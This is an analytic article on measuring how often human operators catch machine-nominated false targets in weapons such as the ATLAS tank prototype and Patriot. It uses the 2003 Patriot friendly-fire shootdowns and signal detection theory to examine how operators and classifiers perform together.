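# Measuring misidentification in weapons whose operators confirm machine-nominated targets

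## How a machine nomination becomes an approved target, and what can be counted

In some weapons and targeting systems, software and a person share the choice of a target. The software searches the feed from a camera, radar or other sensor and proposes an object as a target, which is called a *nomination*. A human operator then looks at the nomination and approves or rejects it. Approval is called a *confirmation*, and the engagement does not go ahead without it. The software half is known as automatic target recognition. Engineers have worked on it since well before the current wave of artificial intelligence (AI), and armies now connect it to tank guns, drones and the staff systems that plan air strikes.

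Governments often answer worries about such weapons by pointing to the operator. *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a June 2026 Bloomberg News report carried by NDTV, quotes a Pentagon official as saying that the department "ensures that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions". How much protection that person provides must be measured. The software nominates the wrong object at some rate, and the weapon fires at that object when the operator fails to notice the error.

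### From the sensor to the trigger

The US Army's Advanced Targeting and Lethality Aided System (ATLAS), a prototype for tank gunnery, is a clear example of the sequence because the Army let reporters sit at the controls in October 2020. C4ISRNET's *How the Army plans to revolutionize tanks with artificial intelligence* (2020) gives the fullest account.

An infrared camera on top of the turret rotates and scans the ground continuously, without the crew having to point it. A machine learning algorithm then picks out possible threats from the images.

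Most current detectors of this type are neural networks. As Karlson, Ban and colleagues (2024) describe in *Analyzing Errors in Controlled Turret System Given Target Location Input*, the network produces a rectangle around the object, a class label and a confidence score between 0 and 1 for each detection. A threshold on that score then determines which detections count, without the operator's involvement. An object that scores below the threshold never becomes a nomination, so the operator has no chance to correct its omission from the list.

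The ATLAS touchscreen shows nominations as still images in a column on the left, while the main part of the display shows whatever the gun is pointing at. A reporter for Breaking Defense (2020) saw close-ups in the column of dummies standing in for enemy infantry and vehicles, and of a real pick-up truck. The picture was black-and-white infrared video. The Army planned to add a second algorithm to rank the nominated targets by how dangerous they were.

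When the operator touches one of the images, the turret turns, the sights settle on the centre of the object, and the fire control system recommends ammunition and a firing mode. In the demonstration, it recommended a burst of air-bursting shells for infantry and a single armour-piercing round for a vehicle. The operator can accept the recommendation and pull the trigger, change the settings before firing, or disengage. The process from detection to trigger can take seconds, as C4ISRNET reported, and crews still have to rely on their own training to verify the algorithm's recommendations.

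An operator who disengages after the gun has swung round has plainly rejected the nomination. An image the operator never touches is harder to classify, because the operator may have judged it false, put it off for something more urgent, or not looked at it at all. Anyone counting errors in a trial has to decide beforehand which of these to record as a rejection.

The 2020 demonstrations did not yield such a record. Breaking Defense reported that the 44 soldiers who had tried the system by then had fired no live ammunition, and that the Army was asking them about the interface. ATLAS also does not do all the searching. The War Zone's *M1 Abrams Tank Tested With Artificial Intelligence Targeting System* quotes an Army engineering psychologist who described the soldier and the software as searching the same scene. Targets that a crew finds unaided are not nominations, so the calculations below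 exclude them.

Other systems spread the steps over several people and show each of them less. Rozouvan, in *Palantir streamlining software and personnel role towards automated targeting*, reports from interviews in May 2026 that in trials of Palantir's software, a soldier approved targets and passed them on over a phone or tablet link. In another example from the company, the software sends a data message to an aircraft's fire control computer, and the pilot confirms only by releasing the missile. If the vendor's descriptions are accurate, the last person to act may never have seen an image of the object.

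### Confirmation and veto

In a *veto* arrangement, by contrast, the system engages unless the operator stops it. The US Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023) draws roughly this distinction. A semi-autonomous weapon is intended to engage only individual targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected, though software may find, identify and cue the candidates. An operator-supervised autonomous weapon can select and engage targets by itself, but the operator can intervene to terminate the engagement. Writers outside the Pentagon usually describe the human as "in the loop" in the first case and "on the loop" in the second.

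The same machine can operate as a veto weapon or a confirmation weapon. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (July 2026) gives the example of the Altius drone, which the American company Anduril has marketed as having an operator on the loop. Anduril's chief executive said in 2023 that when the drone has found a possible target, the operator must still make the final decision. The Altius could therefore be a veto weapon, but its design and operating procedure reportedly make it a confirmation weapon.

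Under the directive, most autonomous weapons need senior officials' approval before development and again before fielding. Semi-autonomous weapons without an autonomous mode are exempt from that review because an operator selects the target, but they must still go through testing and legal review. The distinction between the two categories may be changing. In its targeting doctrine, revised in April 2026, the US military envisions "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", according to NDTV, and a presidential memorandum of June 2026 gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive.

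A single confirmation can also cover more than one object, since the operator may select a "specific target group" such as a particular formation of tanks. Just Security describes a drone swarm sent against a tank formation spotted 20 minutes earlier, which has scattered by the time the drones arrive. Each object needs its own entry in the count, because several mistakes made under one approval could otherwise be recorded as one.

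### Three rates and the formula that joins them

A nomination is *false* when the object is not the kind of target the software labels it as. Three quantities follow.

- The **catch rate**, *c*, is the share of false nominations that the operator rejects.
- The **wrongful rejection rate**, *w*, is the share of correct nominations that the operator rejects.
- The **system misidentification rate** is the share of approved nominations that are false.

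"False" here means misidentified, which is narrower than unlawful. If the software labels the pick-up truck on the ATLAS screen a vehicle, the nomination is correct, but whether anyone may shoot at the truck depends on who is using it and for what. Jatho and Kroll (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence*, argue that a human who recognises a target also works out why that part of the scene might be targetable, which a classifier does not do. An operator may therefore reject a correctly identified tank for a good reason, such as a clinic nearby. Unless a trial records reasons, that decision will raise *w* and look like an error.

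Let *p* be the share of nominations that are correct. Of all nominations, a share 1 − *p* is false, and the operator lets through 1 − *c* of those. A share *p* is correct, and the operator lets through 1 − *w* of those. Dividing the false approvals by all approvals gives

system misidentification rate = (1 − *p*)(1 − *c*) / [(1 − *p*)(1 − *c*) + *p*(1 − *w*)]

This calculation requires no theory of how operators think. It is exact as long as all three inputs describe the same set of nominations. It may not hold if an analyst takes *p* from one test and *c* from another with different objects or operators.

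Suppose software makes 1,000 nominations, 900 correct and 100 false, so *p* = 0.9. The table shows how five imaginary operators would handle them.

| Operator | *c* | *w* | Rejections | False approvals | Correct approvals | System rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 900 | 10% |
| Catches half | 0.5 | 0.05 | 95 | 50 | 855 | 5.5% |
| Catches nine in ten | 0.9 | 0.05 | 135 | 10 | 855 | 1.2% |
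| Rejects 30% at random | 0.3 | 0.3 | 300 | 70 | 630 | 10% |
| Catches nine in ten, very cautious | 0.9 | 0.23 | 300 | 10 | 690 | 1.4% |

With the same software, the share of approvals that are wrong is almost five times as high for the operator who catches half of the wrong nominations as for the one who catches nine in ten. The fourth operator rejects three in ten nominations without looking at them, which leaves the share at 10%, the same as if nobody checked. The fifth rejects just as many but lowers the share to 1.4%. The number of rejections therefore doesn't show how well operators prevent misidentification, and an army that reports that its operators rejected 30% of nominations could be describing either of these two.

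The odds that an approved nomination is false equal (1 − *p*)/*p*, which depends on the software, multiplied by (1 − *c*)/(1 − *w*), which depends on the operator. When *c* equals *w*, the second factor is 1 and the operator's review does not change the odds. If *c* is lower than *w*, the review raises them.

By the same arithmetic, a veto lets through more false nominations than confirmation does when the operator lacks time to judge them all. If the operator who catches nine in ten false nominations at *w* = 0.05 can judge only 600 of the 1,000 nominations, a representative mix, the other 400 do not go ahead under confirmation, and the system rate stays at 1.2%. Under veto those 400 go ahead, including 40 false nominations, and the rate rises to 5%. But confirmation misses more real targets, which could be the worse outcome for a weapon defending a ship against missiles.

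Filling in the table for a real system requires knowing what each object was. On a test range, the organisers know because they put the objects there. In combat, it is easy to log approvals and rejections, but sorting them into true and false nominations requires investigating each object, and few people will inspect one that nobody attacked. Small trials also give imprecise catch rates. A trial with 50 nominations at *p* = 0.9 contains about five false ones, so an operator's mistake on one of them changes the measured catch rate by 20 percentage points.

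### What a classifier's test score leaves out

Developers score a detector on images that were not used to train it and in which people have already marked the objects. Karlson and colleagues list the traditional measures as the probability of detecting a target, the probability of classifying it correctly, and the false alarm rate. Newer work adds recall, the share of all marked objects that the detector finds, and precision, the share of its detections that are correct. No operator approves or rejects detections in these tests, so neither *c* nor *w* can be calculated from the results, however large the image set.

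Precision is the closest measure to *p*, but the two differ. In the usual scoring, a detection counts as correct only if its box overlaps the marked box by enough, so a correctly labelled truck with a badly drawn box counts as an error. In one set of drone images, Karlson and colleagues report an average precision of about 91% with a lenient overlap requirement and about 76% with a strict one. Precision also depends on how many decoys, civilian vehicles and empty fields the test set contains, and a battlefield may contain more of them.

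Officials have nevertheless talked as though the software's score also applied to the software and its operator together. Jatho, a US Navy commander, and Kroll, a computer scientist, quote General Mike Murray, then head of US Army Futures Command, who in 2021 compared target recognition software with a gunner who must get 90% on flash cards to qualify. He could not imagine an algorithm failing to beat that score, and said a human would then decide whether the algorithm was right and pull the trigger. He gave no figure for how often that human decision would be correct. Jatho and Kroll conclude that human-machine teams "must be tested and measured as a system together".

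The Department of Defense includes human error and faulty human-machine interaction in its definition of a weapon "failure" and requires realistic testing, but its directive sets no figure for how often an operator should catch a false nomination. The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* (2023), an expert study for the Department of the Air Force, holds that a human-AI system in use is judged by how well its users do their task. It also found that the Air Force department had no standard, repeatable process for measuring this.

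### Too much reliance, too little, and too little time

*Automation bias* means relying on a machine's output more than its accuracy or the available evidence warrants. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) distinguishes two forms. In an error of commission, a person follows incorrect advice; the paper's example is the US Army's Patriot missile system, which shot down friendly aircraft in 2003. In an error of omission, a person fails to act because the machine gave no alert. Errors of commission directly lower the catch rate. Most of the harm from errors of omission falls outside the three rates, as when a gunner overlooks an enemy vehicle because the software did not list it. However, an operator who checks only the nominations that carry a warning will also let false ones through.

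The opposite bias, rejecting correct advice, raises *w*. Kahn and colleagues discuss the US Navy's Aegis air defence system as a case in which bias against the automation did harm. Jatho and Kroll imagine software that is 98% accurate and a trained human who is 88% accurate, and ask whether the human will question the software under fire. If *p* is 98% and the operator judges 88% of both true and false nominations correctly, the formula implies that out of 1,000 nominations the operator would catch about 18 of the 20 false ones, cutting the system rate from 2% to 0.3%, but would also reject about 118 correct ones. The software would have been right in nearly nine out of ten disagreements. Operators find the right balance hard to strike because learning this from experience gives them a strong incentive to stop disagreeing.

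Time pressure affects both tendencies, but the direction of its effect is not settled. Kahn and colleagues note that time constraints, like workload and stress, can either worsen or reduce automation bias. These systems are nevertheless meant to increase speed. The ATLAS project's slogan was "time is a weapon", and an Army video claimed that an operator could engage three targets in the time it then took to engage one. A crew could use the time saved to look longer at each image or to engage more targets. American forces seem to have done the latter with the Maven Smart System. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* reports that the system helped them strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war in Iran.

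## The 2003 Patriot shootdowns and the tests that preceded them

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, the US Army's Patriot air defence system shot down two friendly aircraft, a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing all three people aboard. In both cases the software labelled a radar track as an incoming missile, and the soldiers meant to supervise it did not stop the engagement. Several inquiries examined the losses, and the Army's own tests had found the classification problem beforehand, so results from testing and combat can be compared, which is rare.

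A Patriot battery has a radar, a set of launchers and a control van where two soldiers run the engagements. A battalion command centre coordinates several batteries. The radar follows each object as a track, and the software classifies the track as an aircraft, a ballistic missile or another kind of threat. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) explains that the operator must confirm an engagement in semi-automatic mode but can only veto it in automatic mode. Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, has worked on Patriot for more than 35 years and took part in the laboratory's study of the two shootdowns.

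Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, a 1970s system for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space, where there was little friendly traffic it could mistake for a target. In its first guidance for Patriot, the Army told crews not to use the mode. That changed in the 1991 Gulf War, when engagements with Iraqi Scud missiles were too fast for a person to take part in every step. According to Hawley, the apparent success of that campaign led the Army to trust the automatic mode more than it should have.

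### The Tornado

The first aircraft lost was a Royal Air Force Tornado, shot down at 2:48 a.m. local time on 23 March 2003. *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), the UK Ministry of Defence's summary of the Royal Air Force inquiry, is the fullest public account. The Tornado was the second of a pair returning from Iraq to a base in Kuwait and had just begun its descent from about 18,000 feet. A nearby Patriot crew was watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when their display showed the symbol for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar signals, coming straight at them. The track did not reply to an electronic query, and the crew fired in self-defence.

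The query was part of identification friend or foe (IFF), a system in which a friendly aircraft's transponder automatically answers a coded signal. The battery could send the encrypted query, Mode 4, but the inquiry concluded that the Tornado's transponder had a fault, most likely a power failure that the cockpit did not display. Coalition aircraft also used an unencrypted mode, Mode 1, but the battery had not loaded the codes for it. A power failure might have prevented that reply too, but the inquiry still counted the missing codes as a contributory factor.

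The lack of an IFF reply was weaker evidence than it must have seemed, because Patriot's software already used it, along with the flight profile, to classify a track as a hostile missile. A crew that took the silence as further evidence for the classification was therefore counting part of the same evidence twice. To catch the error, the crew needed information that the classification had not used, and they had very little. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they reached battalion headquarters by radio through a neighbouring battery. The inquiry thought that a wider picture of the airspace would have made them more likely to recognise the Tornado as friendly. Its description of the battery as "autonomous" refers to this isolation, not to automatic firing.

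The inquiry says the crew had about one minute to decide, and FlightGlobal reports less than a minute, but *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) puts the time at less than 10 seconds. The figures may cover different parts of the engagement, though neither the inquiry nor Hawley says so. The inquiry's figure is more reliable because its investigators had witness statements and the aircraft's data recorder.

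The inquiry found that if the crew had held fire, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But Patriot crews learned to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. Their training had focused on recognising generic threats and covered little about false alarms. FlightGlobal adds that the operators were newly trained and that the same installation had successfully engaged a ballistic missile the day before.

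The published accounts leave it unclear whether the crew had to confirm the engagement or could only veto it. The British summary says the crew launched the missile and had a minute to decide whether to engage, which suggests confirmation. Hawley's later account implies that batteries were already in automatic mode, in which case the crew had a minute to veto the engagement. The crew failed to stop the false nomination in either case, but the Tornado shootdown may not be an example of confirmation failing.

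US Central Command, which ran the war, blamed the misidentification on the transponder. According to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), its investigators found that the crew had followed procedure and the rules of engagement. The British inquiry agreed that the crew had followed the rules but listed those rules among eight contributory factors. Another factor was the software's definition of an anti-radiation missile, which was very broad because it covered the many types in use around the world. The inquiry thought the definition should have been much tighter and based on the missiles Iraq was known to have.

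Several of these factors had a common cause. The inquiry thought that the battery's poor communications might also have made it harder to obtain the Mode 1 codes, so the missing equipment may have weakened two checks at once. *A System Theoretic Safety Analysis of Friendly Fire Prevention* (McCarthy, 2013), a master's thesis on the incident, criticises risk calculations that treat such failures as independent. Before the war, a calculation that multiplied eight small probabilities would have made this accident seem almost impossible.

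### The F/A-18 and the second look

After the Tornado shootdown, batteries began keeping their launchers on standby. A battery could stay in automatic mode, but nothing would fire until someone returned a launcher to ready status. In effect, this added a confirmation step to a weapon that otherwise fired unless an operator vetoed the engagement. Hawley says commanders apparently wanted a "second look" before the system engaged.

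On 2 April, two Navy F/A-18s were flying back to their aircraft carrier past Karbala in central Iraq. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) summarises Central Command's findings of what followed. One Patriot battery reported an Iraqi missile to the battalion command centre, which designated the track as a missile. Seconds later, a second battery closer to the front also reported a missile, which it judged to be heading for itself and the troops it was defending. Each report made the operators at all three places more confident that the threat was real.

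The tactical director, who was in charge of engagements at the command centre, then ordered "Bring your launchers to ready." According to Hawley, he only wanted the batteries to prepare. But the batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, and the director either did not know this or forgot that the first launcher to become ready would fire by itself. Central Command's summary, quoted in NBC News Clone's *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*, fits this account. It says the centre ordered the battery "to launch status", that two interceptors were launched, and that the centre had violated the procedures for obtaining that status. None of these accounts says how many seconds the director had.

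The second look failed because it controlled the launchers but gave the director no new information about the track. He had the same label as before the change, with no extra sensor or time, and he did not realise that he was approving a launch. His order was formally a confirmation, since the engagement could not go ahead without it, and a log would show a human decision between the nomination and the shot. An assessor who counted human steps would have concluded that Patriot was safer on 2 April than on 23 March.

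The second battery's report was weaker confirmation than it appeared if both batteries were wrong for the same reason. Hawley attributes the track to electromagnetic interference between radars and says there was no ballistic missile in the sky. In this account, the interceptor's seeker, which switches on near the end of the flight, locked onto the F/A-18 because it happened to be there. Central Command instead said that the batteries had detected the jet and mistaken it for a missile, but did not explain how. If Hawley is right, the crews were looking at a false track rather than a misidentified aircraft. They needed to ask whether the track corresponded to a real object, and a check designed to tell aircraft from missiles might not have helped.

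### Whether the crews could have stopped it

An Army board of inquiry recommended a formal reprimand for the tactical director. Patriot operators can abort an interceptor in flight, and the board believed he had enough evidence to do so. Hawley considers this an obvious case of hindsight bias. He argues that the crews in both incidents acted as they had been trained to, and as their commanders and the general belief in the system's reliability had encouraged them to. In December 2004, a Central Command spokeswoman told the Washington Post that no disciplinary action was warranted.

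The board's case depends on how long the interceptors were in the air. The pilot radioed that he saw them launch, and NBC News Clone reports his father as saying they destroyed the jet less than 10 seconds later. In that time the director would have had to realise that his order had caused a launch, conclude that the track was false, and get an abort order to the battery. Even if he had the evidence, he may not have had time to use it.

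But Hawley's defence applies better to the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado than to the director. The British inquiry found that the crew had complied with their rules, and it faulted their doctrine and training. In the second incident, Central Command found a breach of procedure, and losing track of the batteries' mode was a mistake even if poor training made it likely.

The two sides also disagree less than the dispute over the reprimand suggests. Hawley quotes the Army board itself as calling Patriot "too lethal" for crews "trained to such a limited standard". A catch rate measures how operators perform with the training, equipment and time they actually have. If the board was right that a better-prepared director would have aborted the shot, that is a reason to expect a higher catch rate from better-prepared directors, but not from the crews in Iraq.

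### What two in eleven measures

Hawley's 2007 report counts 11 Patriot engagements by US units during the war. Nine were successful engagements of ballistic missiles, and the other two shot down the Tornado and the F/A-18. Hawley calls the resulting 18% rate unacceptable. In the terms introduced earlier, it is a system misidentification rate.

The figure is imprecise because there were so few engagements. An exact 95% confidence interval for the long-run rate runs from about 2% to 52%. The interval assumes that the engagements were independent and took place under the same conditions, but the Army changed its procedure between the two losses. The two false nominations were also of different kinds. One of the ten tracks engaged as ballistic missiles was false, and the only track engaged as an anti-radiation missile was the Tornado.

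The crews' catch rate cannot be calculated from this count, because the number of false nominations they rejected is not in the public accounts. Two got through. If the crews rejected 18 others, they caught 90%, and if they rejected none, they caught 0%, but the two losses and the 18% would be the same in either case. More is known about wrongful rejections. The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the Secretary of Defense, found that Patriot had engaged all nine ballistic missiles threatening the areas it was assigned to defend, so no crew had wrongly let one of those pass.

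The same report shows how a small error rate could have produced such a large share of wrong engagements. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties during the 30 days of the war, while Patriot faced nine enemy missiles. Two losses in 41,000 sorties is one in 20,500, but because there were only nine missiles, those two mistakes made up nearly a fifth of all engagements. To keep false approvals to 1% of engagements under the same conditions, the system and its crews together could have misidentified only about one sortie in 450,000.

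These sorties are only a rough denominator, because some aircraft flew nowhere near a Patriot and others passed several. The Defense Science Board thought the roughly 60 deployed batteries could have had millions of opportunities to observe a friendly aircraft. The figures still explain why a developer could truthfully report that misclassification was very rare while an operator who saw an alert had good reason to doubt it. On a test range with a few aircraft and a similar number of missiles, the same software would have had a much lower misidentification rate.

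### What the tests had found

The Army had evidence of the problem before the 2003 war. According to Hawley's 2007 report, a series of operational tests indicated that Patriot's automated engagement logic could misclassify tracks. Software upgrades did not fully fix this, and operator training, tactics and the units' standing procedures did not reflect the findings. Crews still believed the system would not confuse an aircraft with a missile. Hawley also mentions anecdotal reports of near misses in the 1991 Gulf War, when crews used the automatic mode.

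The Defense Science Board also found that Mode 4 IFF had performed very poorly in Iraq, as it had in many training exercises. The board was puzzled that the problem had never received enough support for a lasting fix. The software treated a missing IFF reply as a sign of hostility, even though exercises had shown that friendly aircraft often failed to identify themselves.

Hawley's most important criticism is that the Army assumed operators would compensate for known weaknesses in track classification but did not test whether they could. In the formula's terms, testers had evidence that *p*, the share of nominations that are correct, was lower than crews believed, and they relied on *c* to make up the difference without measuring *c*.

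The way the Army organised its tests made this easy to overlook. It treated soldiers' performance as a matter of supporting the equipment, separate from the performance of the system. Evaluators relied heavily on questionnaires and interviews, which could not reveal a problem the operators did not know about. When human errors did appear, the usual response was to call them isolated training issues to fix later, and Hawley says most were never fixed. He includes his own profession in this criticism. The human factors assessments he reviewed, going back some 20 years, had never discussed whether operators could effectively supervise the automation.

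According to a July 2003 Army briefing, reported in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), Patriot control officers had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for 12 years, and some of the skills they needed to keep track of everything else in the air had atrophied. The Army board criticised the training for relying on rote drills. A crew could pass such drills by carrying out each step correctly, without ever encountering a track that the software had got wrong.

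The gap between the tests and combat cannot be quantified, because Hawley gives no misclassification rate for the earlier tests and the full reports of the Army board and the Defense Science Board are classified. The public record supports only the conclusion that the tests had revealed the type of error but had not established how often a crew would catch it.

### The Patriot Vigilance project and the next test

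In 2004, Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air defence centre at Fort Bliss in Texas, asked the Army Research Laboratory how the force had got into this situation. He worried about operators' lack of vigilance, which gave the Patriot Vigilance project its name, and about what he called their "absolute trust in automation". In an email, he asked how to keep a crew alert through almost 24 hours of boredom before a minute of panic. The researchers spent the summer and autumn reading the inquiry documents, interviewing people around the base and watching crews train. They ran no experiment, so their explanation is an expert reconstruction rather than a measurement.

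They traced the losses to decisions made well before the war. Designers had automated what they could and left the remaining tasks to operators, without working out what those tasks were or whether a person could do them. The project recommended giving operators a real supervisory role and developing much greater expertise in the crews. Hawley, Mares and Giammanco (2006), in *Training for Effective Human Supervisory Control of Air and Missile Defense Systems*, define the aim as "positive human control", meaning that operators decide to shoot or hold fire through conscious problem solving rather than uncritical acceptance of the system's recommendation. This standard is hard to verify because a careful operator and one who approves everything will take the same action when the software is right.

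The Defense Science Board reached similar conclusions. It asked for a fix to Mode 4, safe return corridors for friendly aircraft, better sharing of information between air defence systems, and more operator involvement in engagements. It also wanted crews to practise on confusing scenarios with "unbriefed surprises". But it acknowledged that a heavy missile attack would require a largely automatic Patriot. An operator who takes longer to examine each track may save a friendly aircraft, but may also let a real missile through.

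The Army soon had a chance to test some of these ideas. It wrote a software package, Post-Deployment Build 6, to correct many of the problems seen in Iraq, and added a battalion coordination centre to give the people making engagement decisions a better view of the airspace. The laboratory evaluated human performance in the operational test. The soldiers started training in autumn 2005, and by the following summer they had completed the scheduled events but had not met their performance goals.

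Hawley writes that friendly-fire engagements and the conditions that lead to them were still "all-too-frequent" during the test. He gives no count, so the new catch rate is as uncertain as the old one. Because preparation was poor, nobody could tell whether the errors came from the software, the new command arrangement or inexperienced soldiers. Planners often rewrote events during the test to work around what the soldiers could not do. A catch rate measured on these easier events would probably be higher than the rate in combat.

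The request to release the software nevertheless contained the usual assurances and mostly left out the human performance problems, partly for bureaucratic reasons. When a test finds a fault in equipment, the programme manager has to produce a plan to correct it, and the Army's independent evaluator monitors the plan. The evaluator judged that it had no authority to require anything similar from the commands responsible for training, so a test report could show a low catch rate without anyone having to improve it.

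By 2017, Hawley reported that the Army had accepted that Patriot could be wrong and was teaching trainees how to question its classifications. But training was not substantially longer, and errors like those of 2003 still occurred in operational tests, particularly when events departed from the script. Hawley had also become more doubtful about the remedy, and now thought it was in many respects unreasonable to expect people to supervise a complex automated system reliably. After the F/A-18 shootdown in Iraq in 2003, the Air Force withdrew the Patriot units' authority to engage, even in self-defence, and they did not fire again during the war.

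### When the crew is wrong and the system is right

Giving operators more control does not protect against errors that begin with the crew. On 3 July 1988, the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people aboard. The ship's Aegis air defence system had recorded the aircraft climbing, as a scheduled flight would. Members of the crew were fighting a surface battle and believed the aircraft was an Iranian fighter. They reported that it was descending towards the ship, and the captain acted on their reports.

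No catch rate would have included the error on the Vincennes, because people made the false identification and the software's data contradicted it. Trusting the system more would have helped there, whereas in 2003 trust in the system contributed to the shootdowns. Hawley lists the Vincennes incident among the published warnings that never appeared in Patriot's human factors documents. The incident also shows the risk of instructing operators to doubt the machine, because that helps only operators who have better information than the machine does.

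In the Red Sea on 22 December 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down an F/A-18 from the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman during an attack by Yemen's Houthi forces, then fired at a second F/A-18 and narrowly missed. The two aviators in the first jet ejected and survived. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* reports that the Navy's investigation found the ship had identified the first jet as a Houthi cruise missile. The article does not say whether software or a sailor first applied that label, so the incident cannot be counted as a false nomination by a machine.

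The ship's IFF equipment had failed intermittently, and its data link for sharing aircraft positions had been deteriorating for weeks. Calls to cease fire went unheard or ignored. The cruiser had spent only seven of the previous 45 days operating with the carrier's group, and its crew had taken no part in planning the 21 December attack on the Houthis. The investigators held the captain responsible because his decision was wrong given all the information available to him, but they also found that he had lost situational awareness and that his team could not help him regain it.

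The Patriot crew in 2003 faced a silent aircraft whose transponder had probably failed. On the Gettysburg, the ship's own IFF system was not working, and the sailors on watch did not know it. A crew that believes its equipment is working has little reason to look for another explanation when a friendly aircraft does not show up as friendly.

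## A signal detection model of operator and classifier together

The public record of the Patriot shootdowns contains two false approvals but no catch rate. An analyst can still use signal detection theory to calculate the expected catch rate from how well the operator tells targets from other objects and how much evidence the operator requires before approving one. The theory describes a person and a classifier in the same terms, so it can also describe the two working together.

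### Sensitivity and criterion

Suppose every object on a test range is either a tank, which is a target, or a truck, which is not. An operator looks at an infrared image of each and forms an impression of how much it resembles a tank. Signal detection theory represents that impression as a single number. Tanks score higher on average, but a tank half hidden behind a wall may score low, and a truck with a long load may score high. The tank scores and the truck scores form two overlapping bell-shaped curves.

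*Sensitivity*, written d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the peaks of the two curves, measured in standard deviations. At a d′ of 0 the curves coincide and the operator can only guess. The *criterion* is the score above which the operator says "target". If the criterion is halfway between the peaks, the operator judges 69% of tanks and 69% of trucks correctly at a d′ of 1, 84% at a d′ of 2 and 93% at a d′ of 3. An operator who lowers the criterion finds more tanks and also mistakes more trucks for tanks, but d′ stays the same.

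Saying "target" to a tank is a hit, and saying it to a truck is a false alarm. When an operator reviews nominations, the hit rate is 1 − *w* and the false alarm rate is 1 − *c*, where *w* is the wrongful rejection rate and *c* the catch rate. (Some work on human oversight, such as Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, treats the machine's error as the signal, which makes a catch a hit.) Sensitivity follows from the two rates:

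d′ = *z*(1 − *w*) − *z*(1 − *c*)

Here *z* converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve. Two of the imaginary operators described earlier caught nine in ten false nominations. The very cautious one has a d′ of 2.0, and the other, who wrongly rejected far fewer nominations, has a d′ of 2.9. The operator who rejected 30% of nominations at random has a d′ of 0. A catch rate reported without *w* therefore doesn't show how well an operator can tell targets apart.

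The best place for the criterion depends on the costs of the two errors and on prevalence, which here means the share *s* of objects that are targets. Let *U* be the cost of a false alarm divided by the cost of a miss, with each cost measured as how much worse the error is than the right answer. The best criterion is then the score at which

β = *U* × (1 − *s*)/*s*

where β is how many times likelier that score is to come from a target than from a non-target. If half the objects are tanks and missing a tank is twice as bad as mistaking a truck for one, β is 0.5. The operator should say "target" even when the evidence favours a truck by nearly two to one. If only one object in ten is a tank, β rises to 4.5. On a scale with its zero halfway between the peaks, the criterion lies at ln β / d′, which is −0.69 when β is 0.5 and d′ is 1.

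### Adding a device that answers yes or no

In *Maximal benefits and possible detrimental effects of binary decision aids*, Meyer and Kuchar (2020) model a person who has their own evidence about an object and also receives a yes or no from a device such as an alarm. Software that either nominates an object or passes over it is such a device. The device has its own d′ and a criterion that its designers set.

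A "yes" from the classifier makes it more likely that the object is a target, so the operator needs less evidence of their own to be equally certain and should lower the criterion. The formula then uses the share of targets among objects that received a "yes" instead of their share among all objects. After a "no", the operator should raise the criterion.

In Meyer and Kuchar's example, the person and the device both have a d′ of 1, half the objects are targets, and a miss is counted as twice as bad as a false alarm. The device's criterion is −0.3, so it flags 79% of targets and 42% of non-targets. The person's best criterion is −0.69 without the device, −1.32 when the device flags an object and 0.31 when it does not.

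To find the most that such a pair could achieve, Meyer and Kuchar varied the device's criterion and let the person respond in the best possible way each time. Two detectors with a d′ of 1 reach about 1.3 together. If the device's d′ is 0.5, the pair reaches about 1.08, and if it is 2, the pair reaches about 2.06. A simple expression, which they fitted to the computed values, comes close to all of them:

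d′eff = √(d′H² + d′A² − 0.3 d′H d′A)

Here d′H is the operator's sensitivity, d′A the classifier's and d′eff the pair's. With the criterion halfway between the peaks of the two distributions, raising d′ from 1 to 1.3 cuts errors from 309 to 258 per 1,000 objects. Adding an operator with a d′ of 1 to a classifier with a d′ of 2 cuts errors from about 159 to 152 per 1,000.

A yes-or-no answer also discards information, because a borderline object and an obvious one get the same answer. If the device passed on its full score, two detectors that each have a d′ of 1 could together reach 1.41. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) finds, in a signal detection analysis of confidence scores, that a less accurate AI can help a person more than a more accurate one if its scores better distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones. A targeting display that showed the classifier's score might let operators be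 stricter with marginal nominations, provided that false nominations do score lower.

### When the operator sees only the nominations

The person in Meyer and Kuchar's model can call an object a target even if the device did not nominate it, but a confirming operator cannot. Suppose their example involves 1,000 objects, half of them targets. The device nominates 394 targets and 210 non-targets, so *p*, the share of nominations that are correct, is 65%. The operator cannot confirm the other 106 targets.

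Only the operator's criterion after a yes from the classifier now matters. With that criterion at −1.32, the operator catches 21% of the false nominations (43 of 210) and wrongly rejects 3% of the correct ones (14 of 394). That leaves 167 false approvals and 380 correct ones, a system misidentification rate of 31%, compared with 35% without the operator.

The combined sensitivity in this example drops from 1.3 to about 1.14, because nobody can recover the targets that the device missed. Meyer and Kuchar's maxima are therefore too high for a weapon of this kind. A designer could reverse part of the loss by lowering the device's criterion to −0.9, which raises the combined sensitivity to about 1.19. The operator would then review 787 nominations instead of 604, and 328 of the 787 would be false.

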